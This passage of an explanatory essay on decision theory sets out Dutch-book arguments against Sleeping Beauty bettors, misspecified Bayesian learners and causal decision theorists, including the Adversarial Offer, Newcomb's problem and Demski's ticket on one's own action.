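so she buys. Conitzer diagnoses a selection bias. In the white room, she counts the black-room purchases that go well, but the one that would go badly happens only if Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and she already knows that it didn't happen.

The bookmaker needs to see only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see. Conitzer stresses that she would still accept the bets even if the bookmaker explained his whole strategy in advance. She loses £2 however the coins land, so the loss doesn't depend on their chances. Her acceptance does depend on her beliefs, particularly the belief that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. She could avoid the loss by denying this, but Conitzer thinks that would be unreasonable unless she had a special reason to think colour affects her decisions. He adds that the book would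 still work if she were only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

Conitzer also replaces the forgetful Beauty with two women, one for white rooms and one for black, who think alike and share an account. The same bets cost them £2. He is more cautious about this case because a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one person.

Hitchcock's rule explains why Betty and the thirder aren't irrational, but it doesn't settle the other cases. The bookmaker needs no secret information to exploit Delia, who knows at seven that she may get drunk and knows at ten what her credence is. The rule might also count some irrational people as rational. Someone who breaks the probability axioms because she has missed a complicated logical truth may lose only to a bookmaker who has spotted it, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that whether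 her credences are consistent doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The book against the halfer raises a further worry, because the bookmaker sells her an extra ticket on heads exactly when the ticket is worthless. The procedure ensures this even if he doesn't know it, so she could refuse to bet at even odds and still have a credence of 1/2. In Conitzer's book the extra ticket wins, but the number of tickets still depends on the coin.

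### Learners with the wrong model

So far, the bookmaker has exploited people who had a bad plan or expected to judge badly later. A person may instead apply Bayes's rule correctly to a false theory of how the evidence is produced, which economists call a misspecified theory. Catonini and Lanzani ask whether a bookmaker can exploit such a person.

In the main example, Larry wants to see the New Year fireworks, which may be in the square, at the marina or in the park. A different bus goes to each place, and he takes the first one that comes. He is equally likely to catch each bus, wherever the fireworks are. If he arrives and finds no fireworks, he regrets not leaving a little earlier, and has credence 3/4 that the previous bus would have taken him to them. The buses come in a repeating order of square, marina, park. So at the marina he thinks the square three times as likely as the park,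 in the park he thinks the marina three times as likely as the square, and in the square he thinks the park three times as likely as the marina.

The bookmaker has one bet ready for each place where Larry may be disappointed. Larry wins £9 if the fireworks are in his favoured place and pays £10 if they are in the other. He expects to gain 3/4 × £9 − 1/4 × £10 = £4.25, so he accepts. But wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to find them and not bet, to win £9, or to lose £10, so he loses about £0.33 on average.

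Catonini and Lanzani call this a Dutch book, though it is weaker than the books above, since Larry may well come home £9 richer. They define two kinds, both made up of bets on the state alone, one for each thing the person may have observed:

- A *deterministic* Dutch book never leaves him better off in total, in any state or by any route through the evidence, and sometimes leaves him worse off.
- A Dutch book in their wider sense never gives him a positive average result in any state, and in at least one state gives him a negative one.

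The averages are calculated from the correct data-generating process, meaning the true probability of each observation given each state. In the example, these probabilities are the one-third chances of catching each bus. They do not include any probability for where the fireworks are.

Larry is safe from deterministic books. Before he leaves home, whatever he thinks about the fireworks is an average of the credences he might end up with, since he may learn the answer wherever they are. More generally, people who update by Bayes's rule with the wrong probabilities for the evidence are safe from deterministic books, as long as they don't believe in states that the evidence has ruled out. To be safe from the wider kind, a person must also use the correct probabilities for the evidence and derive all his credences from one prior. (Strictly, he may have a ranked list of priors, and move to the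 next when something happens that the earlier ones gave no chance.)

Larry could defend himself. Suppose he initially thought the three places equally likely, and believes that the bus just after the right one is three times as likely to come first as the other wrong one. His credences of 3/4 then follow by Bayes's rule. On his model, the bets make him money on average in every state, because he wins £9 three times as often as he loses £10. He and the bookmaker disagree about the buses, as the trader at the dial and her bookmaker disagreed about the jam, and nobody can settle who is losing money without finding out how the buses run.

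Catonini and Lanzani give a business example of the same mistake. A start-up treats its successes at successive milestones as independent, when one success makes the next more likely. After four successes, a start-up that began at even odds has credence 16/17, or about 0.94, that it is a good firm, when the correct figure is about 0.87. An investor then offers it cheap loans that give him half the firm if it proves to be bad. If the start-up instead has a success, two failures and another success, its credence is 1/2, which is too low, and he offers to buy the firm outright. On average, he makes money whether the firm is good or bad.

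Catonini and Lanzani also apply the theorem to a large population, in which different people have made different observations. The average over possible observations then becomes an actual total. They suggest that this puts "divided" populations, whose members hold different priors, at a disadvantage. The bus example shows how. Suppose 900 people go to see the fireworks, and everyone knows the truth about the buses. They hold three different priors, with 300 people to each:

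| Group | Square | Marina | Park | Accepts the bet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The marina |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | The park |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | The square |

Each group splits evenly across the three buses, and the bookmaker offers Larry's bets to everyone who misses the fireworks. At the marina, the 100 people from group 1 have credence 0.75 that the fireworks are in the square, so they accept. Those from groups 2 and 3 have credences of 0.5 and 0.25, so they refuse. If the fireworks are in the square, the 100 people from group 1 at the marina win £900 and the 100 from group 2 in the park lose £1,000, so the population loses £100 overall. By symmetry, it loses the same amount if the fireworks are at the marina or in the park.

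No one in this population has made a mistake. They are all coherent, update correctly and use the right model, and each would be safe if he applied his own prior wherever the bus took him. The loss is the one Ruth and Leo suffered, spread over 900 people, and each person who accepts expects to gain £4.25. Unless they share their money, the total loss gives none of them a reason to change his prior.

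The result therefore requires an objectively correct distribution for the evidence, but not for the state. For a single person such as Larry, "he loses on average in every state" is meaningless until we say how likely each bus is. For the population, the even spread of people over the buses replaces these probabilities, and we can confirm it by counting. If most of group 1 had happened to catch the marina bus on a night when the fireworks were in the square, the population would have made a net gain.

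Catonini and Lanzani prove that the bookmaker can design a profitable book without having the distribution exactly right, as long as his errors are small enough compared with the incoherence he finds in the other person's credences using his model. In Larry's case, the error must be smaller than a factor of three. Suppose the bookmaker offers him £1 against £2.99 instead of £9 against £10. Larry still accepts, since he expects to gain about a quarter of a penny. The bookmaker now profits on average in every state unless the bus on which Larry wins is at least 2.99 times as likely as the bus on which he loses. At £9 against £10, the bookmaker would lose money on average if it were more than about 1.11 times as likely.

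## A buyer whose choice the seller has predicted

People who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) lose money on Conitzer's bets against Sleeping Beauty. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a pair of offers that takes money from people who follow EDT's main rival, causal decision theory (CDT). In the paper's example, a seller predicts which of two boxes a buyer will choose and leaves that box empty. The buyer knows this, but if he follows CDT, he buys a box anyway.

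### Newcomb's problem

EDT and CDT agree about the trader with the jammed machine, because she thinks her moves help make it run. They disagree about acts that are evidence for something without causing it.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the person chooses, a predictor who is almost always right puts the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicts that the person will take only that box.

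| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Someone who follows EDT weights each result by how likely it is given the act. If she is 95% confident in the prediction, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supposes, taking one box is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000 to her. Taking both is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000, so she takes one box.

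Someone who follows CDT reasons that her choice can't change whether the million is already in the box. So she uses the same probability *q* that it is there for both acts. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both whatever *q* is.

EDT and CDT both reject the student's argument against revising for her exam. Both require the states to be independent of the acts, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that CDT's founders all accepted a definition based on what would happen if the person chose each act.

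Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. People who take one box usually leave much richer than people who take both. Defenders of taking both reply that business-class passengers are also richer than other passengers, but not because they fly business class. They also argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to become disposed to take one box before the prediction is made, and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

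Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem may leave someone with less money than she could have had, but nobody has taken money from her. If she expects the opaque box to be empty, she won't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which someone who follows CDT voluntarily loses money she could have kept.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller has two boxes, Left and Right. Each costs $1, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in every box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer values every dollar equally, and he cannot make his choice unpredictable to her by randomizing.

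| | She predicted Left | She predicted Right | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys Left | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys Right | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that she failed to predict it and put $3 inside. She therefore expects to gain

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

A buyer who follows EDT uses the same 25%, expects to lose $0.25 on either box, and buys nothing.

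A buyer who follows CDT asks how likely each box is to contain money without treating his choice as evidence. Let *l*, *r* and *n* be his probabilities that she predicted Left, Right and neither, so that *l* + *r* + *n* = 1. Left contains money unless she predicted Left, so the probability that it does is *r* + *n*. For Right it is *l* + *n*. The two probabilities add up to

*l* + *r* + 2*n* = 1 + *n*,

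which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have a probability of one half or more of containing money, and by his calculation that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 after he has paid for it. So he buys.

For example, suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that she predicted Left, a 30% chance that she predicted Right, and a 20% chance that she predicted neither. He therefore thinks Right has a 70% chance of containing money, and he expects to gain $1.10 by buying it. But once he has paid his dollar, he treats the purchase as evidence about her prediction, as anyone else would. His probability that Right contains money falls to 25%, so the box he bought for $1 is now worth $0.75 to him. He could have predicted this change before he paid.

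The loss is only an expected one, since the buyer may well find $3. He can't dismiss it as he might dismiss a bookmaker's opinion of a coin, because he agrees with the seller about how accurate her predictions are. But he can still ask which probability should count, the 70% he used when choosing or the 25% he accepted a moment later. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two theories dispute the meaning of "expectation", so they go on to look for a sure loss.

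### Twenty cents to avoid the boxes

The seller could let the buyer return his box for a small fee, which the buyer would gladly pay once he regretted his purchase. But a buyer who knows about this offer in advance may see that he would return any box he bought, and so buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have the seller make the additional offer before offering the boxes.

On Sunday the seller predicts what the buyer will choose when she offers him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. He knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

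If he follows CDT, he knows on Monday that he will buy one of the boxes unless he pays. Tuesday's purchase is not one of the acts he is choosing between on Monday, so he predicts it as he would any other event and treats it as evidence about what the boxes contain. Whichever box he buys will have a 25% chance of containing $3, so he expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday and pays the $0.20 to avoid that.

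He is now $0.20 poorer, whatever the boxes contain, and he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. He can still be accused of taking a sure loss even if he believes that his choices affect what is in the boxes, because their contents make no difference to someone who buys no box. But like the trader who paid to lock the Allais switch, he did not expect to follow the plan that would have cost him nothing. If he had refused on Monday, he would have bought a box on Tuesday, and he might have won $2.

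A person who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore think that the buyer is exposed to the Dutch book because he expects to buy a box on Tuesday, not because he follows CDT on Monday.

A bookmaker should need no information that the bettor lacks. The seller seems to break this rule, because she knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer in a note that someone else could make the predictions, fill the boxes and give them to her closed. She would then know no more about the contents than the buyer does.

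### If the buyer doubts the seller's accuracy

Oesterheld and Conitzer give the buyer and the seller the same estimate of her accuracy and do not consider what happens if they disagree, but it is easy to work out. Suppose the seller still puts her accuracy at 0.75, while the buyer puts it at *a*. On Monday, he values a purchase on Tuesday at

(1 − *a*) × $3 − $1 = 2 − 3*a* dollars.

The value 2 − 3*a* is positive if *a* is below 2/3. He would want to pay $0.20 to avoid the purchase only if that value is less than −0.20, so *a* must be above about 0.733.

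| Accuracy he believes | What he expects on Monday from buying a box | Does he pay $0.20 to cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +$0.20 | No |
| 0.70 | −$0.10 | No |
| 0.75 | −$0.25 | Yes |
| 0.90 | −$0.70 | Yes |

If the buyer puts the seller's accuracy at 0.60, he expects to gain $0.20, while the seller expects to gain $0.25. They are like Ruth and Leo, who bet on rain because they disagreed about its probability. The buyer's choice doesn't depend on CDT, since an EDT buyer with the same estimate would also expect to gain $0.20 and buy a box. If the seller is right about her accuracy, she will profit from both buyers, but only because they underestimate it.

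The two theories disagree again when the buyer estimates the seller's accuracy, *a*, at 0.70. A buyer who follows EDT doesn't buy a box. One who follows CDT keeps his $0.20 on Monday, because he expects to lose only $0.10 on Tuesday, and then buys a box. His estimate of her accuracy doesn't affect that purchase, because *a* does not appear in the calculation he uses to value one box at $0.50 or more.

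A buyer can also overrate the seller's accuracy. If he puts it at 0.90, he will pay up to $0.70 to avoid a sale from which she expects to make only $0.25. If they both put it at 0.75, she would rather he refused Monday's offer, because she expects to make $0.25 from the sale and would get only $0.20 for cancelling it.

The buyer's belief about the seller's accuracy therefore determines whether he pays on Monday. The seller doesn't have to share this belief, but she has to know that he holds it to predict that he will pay. Both can see that paying $0.20 is worse than refusing both offers, whatever they believe about her accuracy.

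The purchase on Tuesday depends on a different belief, that the seller filled the boxes as she described. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that she kept all the money, and that otherwise Left and Right are equally likely to be the one empty box. He then gives each box a 25% chance of containing $3, even before he takes his own choice into account. He buys nothing on Tuesday, so he has no reason to pay on Monday.

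### Whether the buyer can be unpredictable

The seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a defender of CDT could make that nobody can predict such a buyer well enough. The buyer will take one of the boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the box she expects him to leave. He thinks at least one box has an even chance of containing the money, so he expects to gain at least $0.05 by buying that box for $1. She expects to gain $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or $0.055.

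People find it hard to be unpredictable even when they try. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who had read a deterministic program's source code could predict its choices, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

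If the buyer has a coin whose result the seller can't predict, he can toss it to choose a box. A seller who expects him to buy will leave only one box empty, so the buyer has at least an even chance of finding $3 and expects to gain at least $0.50. But under CDT he never has a reason to prefer tossing the coin. He values the toss at the average of what he thinks the two boxes are worth, which can't exceed the value of the better one. He will consider tossing only if the boxes seem equally good, and even then he may prefer to break the tie another way, such as alphabetically. The seller could also try to break the tie by adding a cent to one box.

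The seller can also deter the buyer from tossing the coin. Suppose she watches him choose and empties both boxes if he tosses it. Tossing would then cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT gives him a reason not to do it, and he goes back to buying the box that looks better. This requires the seller to see how he chooses, which Oesterheld and Conitzer think is no less realistic than predicting what he chooses.

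Alternatively, she could leave both boxes empty if she *predicts* that he will toss a coin. This may fail, because a buyer who suspects she has predicted a toss will think the boxes are empty and keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she could tempt him with a larger prize. She would then need to predict more accurately to make a profit. If he thinks there is a 50% chance both boxes are empty, she may have to offer more than $4 to be sure of tempting him. At an accuracy of 0.75, a $4 prize would cost her $1 on average, which is all she receives for the box.

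Another defender might say that CDT was never meant for people whose choices others can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it strange to rule out the Adversarial Offer on these grounds, since the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages.

### Looking for a choice he won't regret

Some causal theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to the person once he knows he will make it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but no choice in the Adversarial Offer is. If the buyer knows he will take Left, there is at least a 75% chance that Right contains $3, so he would expect to gain at least $1.25 by switching. If he knows he will buy nothing, each box has at least a 75% chance of containing $3, so he would expect to gain at least $1.25 by buying one.

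Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks this answers the objection. He says Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of CDT evaluates the boxes by what the buyer believed before he began to deliberate. In the version Schwarz prefers, the chosen option must have the highest expected utility by the buyer's credences when he chooses it. No option meets this condition, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect to make a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

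Even indecision is unstable if its outcome is predictable. Schwarz sees no appeal in the view that buying a box is right in this case. Buying nothing may be better, in which case the buyer loses no money. Or there may be no rational choice on Tuesday, in which case the buyer should pay the $0.20 if he expects to buy a box. Schwarz is unsure how bad that would be, but he denies that both steps of a sure loss would have been permissible under CDT, since buying the box would not have been.

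This reply defends CDT against the charge that it recommends the purchase, but it gives the buyer little help, because he still has to do something on Tuesday, while someone who follows EDT can walk away. It also makes the Monday payment depend on another belief the parties might not share. If the buyer thinks the seller can't predict how his indecision will end, and she thinks she can, he will refuse her Monday offer and both will expect to gain on Tuesday.

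Schwarz finds another example, from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, more puzzling. A person takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects him to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one before.

Suppose he takes A. If he is going to swap, the predictor has probably left B empty and put the debt in A, so swapping saves him $100 for a fee of $60. If he is going to keep A, it is probably empty and B probably contains $100, so swapping would gain him $100 for the same fee. Either way, CDT favours swapping, so he swaps and probably ends up with an empty box and $60 less. If he had followed EDT, he would have kept A and probably broken even.

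The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could say that he had no stable choice, but swapping is a stable choice here. The person values the swap at more than $60 only if he thinks the predictor is accurate enough. If her mistakes are equally likely to fall on either of the other two boxes, he has to put her accuracy above about 0.73. He is certain to lose the $60 only if she never makes a mistake.

Schwarz reports that Gallow compares the person's earlier and later selves to people who each act rationally but together ruin a shared resource. Schwarz doubts the comparison because both selves want the largest total payoff. He thinks the set-up favours people who follow EDT, as Newcomb's problem does. A person who follows CDT probably started with a debt of $100 in the box, and one who follows EDT probably with nothing in it.

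### Monday's buyer and Tuesday's buyer

Dutch books over time are weaker evidence of irrationality if a person has good reason to judge things differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, someone who follows CDT will pay to commit himself to taking one box if he gets the chance before the predictor studies him. Afterwards he will want both boxes. He can defend the change on the grounds that his commitment could have affected the prediction, while nothing he does now can. Someone who follows EDT changes in a similar way if both boxes are transparent. He will pay to commit himself to taking one box before he looks, but will take both once he has seen what they contain.

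Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the buyer who pays $0.20 has no such defence. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over it on Monday than on Tuesday, and he learns nothing about the boxes between the two days. His judgement changes only because buying a box, which was a future event on Monday, is a present choice on Tuesday.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, makes a similar diagnosis. When someone who follows CDT chooses an act, he ignores what it would indicate about things it can't affect. After he has acted, he uses the same evidence in his later decisions. Ahmed argues that he can therefore be given sequences of choices in which he is certain to lose, and concludes that CDT is wrong.

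In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer describes one of Ahmed's examples. A person can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that he would take it alone, and a debt of $50 if she predicted that he would take both. After choosing but before looking inside, he must bet on whether the prediction was right. He can bet that it was right, to win $25 or lose $75, or that it was wrong, to win $75 or lose $25.

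| What he does | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a debt |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Takes one box, bets "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both boxes, bets "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Takes both boxes, bets "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

If the buyer is more than 75% confident in the predictor, he will bet "right", and he knows this when he chooses the boxes. Suppose he follows CDT and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to contain $50 or a debt. Taking one box is then worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25 to him, and taking both is worth −$15, so he takes both. He is certain to lose $15, but he could have guaranteed himself $25 by taking one box and betting "wrong".

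As with the opt-out, the buyer has to believe in the predictor for the losing sequence to appeal to him, but $25 is better than −$15 whatever the probabilities. Spencer nevertheless thinks each choice is rational. He treats the person's earlier and later selves as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defends CDT in a similar way. He argues that a person controls only his present choice and should regard his future choices as he would somebody else's, so a better sequence that he can't bring about now is irrelevant to what he should do now.

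Spencer doesn't think this defence extends to every case. He and Ian Wells invented a problem, The Frustrater, in which a person takes either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. The boxes contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor predicted that she would take A, all the money is in B. If the prediction was B, it is all in A. If the prediction was the envelope, each box contains $50. If she follows CDT, she doesn't treat her choice as evidence of what the boxes contain, so her values for them add up to $100 and she values at least one at $50 or more. She therefore takes a box, which usually turns out to be empty.

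Now suppose she can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face The Frustrater. She expects to take an empty box in Room 2, so she chooses Room 1, although she could have had $40 for certain by taking the envelope in Room 2. If her two selves both think A and B are equally likely to contain the $100, both value either box at $50 and the envelope at $40. They therefore agree that every option in Room 2 is better than $35, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

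Spencer proposes that if one choice lets a person secure some amount for certain and another can only give her less, she will always prefer the first if she is rational. He restricts this to people who know that they will choose rationally, because someone who knows she will choose badly may have good reason to limit her options. He says that the person who enters Room 1 is right to protect herself, but that a rational person wouldn't need to.

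The same principle counts against the buyer who pays on Monday. If he refuses to pay, he can make sure he loses nothing, but if he pays, he is certain to lose $0.20. His two selves aren't in a prisoner's dilemma either. If they ignore what a purchase would reveal, they agree that buying one of the boxes is worth $0.50 or more, buying nothing is worth zero, and paying to cancel is worth −$0.20.

He could avoid paying by choosing a policy for both days and sticking to it, as a resolute trader does to avoid the Allais pump. Refusing both offers is better than paying, whatever the boxes contain, so someone who compares policies won't pay. But the prediction was made on Sunday, so on Monday CDT recommends refusing that day's offer and buying a box on Tuesday, a policy that avoids the sure loss but still loses money in expectation.

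Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it hard to say when such a policy should begin. Suppose that on Thursday a man decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday the predictor studies him, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. If he follows the policy he would have chosen on Thursday, he takes one box, because a commitment made then could have affected the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would have been on Saturday, and he would have taken both boxes. A causal theorist may not want the choice on Saturday to depend on whether the man had a decision to make about a peppermint on Thursday. It is also unclear what policy would help if the buyer's wife made Monday's decision from their joint account.

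Some dispute that changes of this kind count especially against CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) notes that critics have charged both CDT and EDT with inconsistency over time. It argues that, under the assumptions about belief that make these charges valid, every decision theory that satisfies a pair of attractive postulates has a similar problem. That would weaken the case for preferring EDT because of its record over sequences of choices, but it would not help the buyer on Tuesday, when he faces a single decision and expects to regret it.

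### A more cautious buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to CDT in its usual form, but they suggest a change to the theory that would still let a causal theorist take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities for the contents of the boxes, such as one on which Left is probably empty and another on which Right is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. If the worst set for each box gives it a 25% chance of containing money, he expects to lose $0.25 by buying either one, so he buys nothing. Such a buyer is ambiguity-averse, like the people in Ellsberg's experiment, so he may avoid losing to this seller but still lose a cent to Elga and Gustafsson's bookmaker.

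Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends CDT against The Frustrater by appealing to risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a person values an option by starting with its worst possible result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. In his example, Solomon squares the probability, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%.

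Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box. A box then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100, so she values it at

0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25.

She takes the envelope and its $40. Solomon argues that The Frustrater combines two old problems, unstable choices and risk aversion. A causal theorist who thinks risk aversion is irrational can reject the preference for the envelope for the same reason he rejects the Allais preferences.

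But she can't keep those probabilities once she is sure she will take the envelope. If she thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are evenly spread, each box has a 95% chance of containing at least $50. Each box is then worth about $45 to her, more than the envelope. Solomon deals with this by letting her take account of her inclinations as she deliberates. With these figures, she ends up indifferent between all three options, with credence 0.85 that she will take the envelope and about 0.07 for each box.

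Solomon says that a risk-averse person will expect $40 in Room 2 and so prefer it to the $35 in Room 1. That is true only if she is sure she will take the envelope. If there is a 15% chance that she takes a box, which will probably be empty, Room 2 is worth about $30 to her by the same squared weighting, so she would still choose Room 1. She would have to be considerably more risk-averse to be content with the envelope when sure of taking it.

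Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, but his method gives a similar result there. A buyer who squares his probabilities will turn down a box he thinks has a 50% chance of containing $3, because he values the purchase at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25. But if he becomes sure he will buy nothing, the seller has probably predicted this and filled both boxes. If her mistakes are split evenly between the other two predictions, each box has an 87.5% chance of containing money. He then values a box at about $1.30 after subtracting the $1 price, so he wants to buy one after all. His deliberation settles only when he is about 95% sure he will buy a box.

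On Monday, he is then even more willing to pay the seller to cancel the sale. He treats the 25% chance that his box will contain $3 as only 1/16, so he would pay about $0.80 to avoid buying a box. He would be content to buy nothing only if he were so risk-averse that he treated an 87.5% chance of winning as no better than a one-in-three chance.

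## A bet on one's own action, bought before the choice and sold during it

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller can take money from people who follow CDT, but only by setting up the right pair of boxes. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a Dutch book that a bookmaker could attach to a choice somebody already faces. Such a book works on a person who values an act differently when she predicts that she will do it than when she is deciding whether to do it. Demski first described one in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) and replaced it with a more careful argument in 2020.

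### Two estimates of the same act

Suppose the trader may open one of two drawers and keep whatever is inside. A predictor has guessed which one she will open and has put $20 in the other. The guess has an 80% chance of being right. The trader hasn't decided which drawer to open, and thinks she is equally likely to open either. She can estimate the value of opening the top drawer in two ways.

- The evidential estimate, written edt(*a*), is the average result *given that* she does act *a*. If she opens the top drawer, the predictor probably expected her to, so there is only a 20% chance that the money is there. So edt(top) = 0.2 × $20 = $4.
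- The causal estimate, written cdt(*a*), is the average result *on the supposition that* she does *a*, with everything that *a* doesn't influence left as it is. The money is already in one of the drawers, and while she is undecided she thinks it is equally likely to be in either. So cdt(top) = 0.5 × $20 = $10.

Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates acts by supposing them in the second way, whatever it says an act influences. He includes timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that a person should choose as if settling the conclusion of every process that reasons as she does. That theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so it isn't CDT in the usual sense.

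### The ticket

Before the trader chooses, the bookmaker offers her a ticket on the top drawer. If she opens that drawer, the ticket pays $10 minus whatever she finds there, so she receives $10 if the drawer is empty and owes $10 if it contains $20. If she opens the bottom drawer, the ticket is void and she doesn't get her money back.

At this stage her choice is a future event that she can only predict. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she will open the top drawer, and that she will find $4 on average if she does. The ticket is worth

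0.5 × ($10 − $4) = $3

to her, and the bookmaker charges $2, so she buys it.

As she chooses a drawer, he offers to buy the ticket back for $1. She can now open either drawer and either sell the ticket or keep it. If she follows CDT, she expects that she would find $10 if she opened the top drawer, which would make the ticket worth $10 − $10 = $0. Opening the bottom drawer would void the ticket, so it would again be worth nothing. Selling the ticket adds $1 whichever drawer she opens, so she sells.

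| | Without the trades | With both trades |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the drawer with the money | $20 | $19 |
| She opens the empty drawer | $0 | −$1 |

She is $1 worse off whichever drawer she opens and wherever the money is. The bookmaker could take almost $3 by charging slightly less than $3 for the ticket and buying it back for a cent. In general, the most he can take is the probability of the act multiplied by the gap between the two estimates. If edt(*a*) is higher, he reverses the ticket so that it pays what she gets from the act minus cdt(*a*).

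Her estimate of the predictor's accuracy affects only whether she buys the ticket. If her estimate is *x*, the ticket is worth 10*x* − 5 dollars to her before she chooses, so she pays $2 only if *x* is above 0.7. If she thinks the predictor is right 65% of the time, the ticket is worth $1.50 to her, and the bookmaker has to charge less than that. He needs to know her estimate to set a price she will accept, but neither of them needs to know the true accuracy. Once she has made both trades, she has lost $1 however accurate the predictor is.

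In the 2019 version, the person buys a bet while choosing and gives it up afterwards. Demski used a standard puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted whether a man will stay in the city or run, and waits for him in the predicted place. The man thinks he is equally likely to do either. Using CDT, he calculates a 50% chance of escaping as he chooses, so he pays 1 unit of utility for a bet that pays 3 if he survives. Once he has acted, he takes his act as evidence of where Death is and sees no chance of surviving. He then accepts half a unit in return for agreeing to pay 3 if he survives. The 3-unit payments cancel out, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies.

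### What the bookmaker assumes

The trader must assign the act a positive probability just before she chooses. If she were certain that she wouldn't open the top drawer, she would pay nothing for a ticket on opening it. Her evidential estimate would also be undefined, because the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero.

Demski also assumes that the bets don't change any other probabilities. He defends this as normal for Dutch books, where one doesn't usually ask "is accepting the bet against X going to make X more probable?" That is true of most textbook examples, where the bets are on coins or the weather. But the assumption is less natural when the bet is about what the bettor herself will do, and the trader with the jammed machine had good reason to reject it.

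Demski answers that people bet on elections in which they can vote, and nobody thinks that this exempts them from the laws of probability. He also mentions an argument he has heard from philosophers, in which an imp on your shoulder predicts your acts without influencing them. The imp's credences about what you will do should be coherent, so yours should be too. A commenter pointed out that the imp never has to choose an act, so it never reaches the stage at which the trader sells her ticket. Demski agreed and said that he didn't consider the imp a strong argument.

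Finally, the bookmaker must know nothing that the trader doesn't. This is the easiest assumption to defend. He uses only her probability of opening the top drawer and her two estimates, all of which she knows. He doesn't know which drawer she will open or where the money is, and his plan works in every case.

### Whether she would make both trades

Knowing the whole plan in advance may not protect a trader, even though she can see that she will sell the ticket for $1 whatever she does and so shouldn't pay $2 for it. In the 2019 version, the second offer doesn't depend on whether she accepted the first, and the bookmaker can arrange the offers the same way here.

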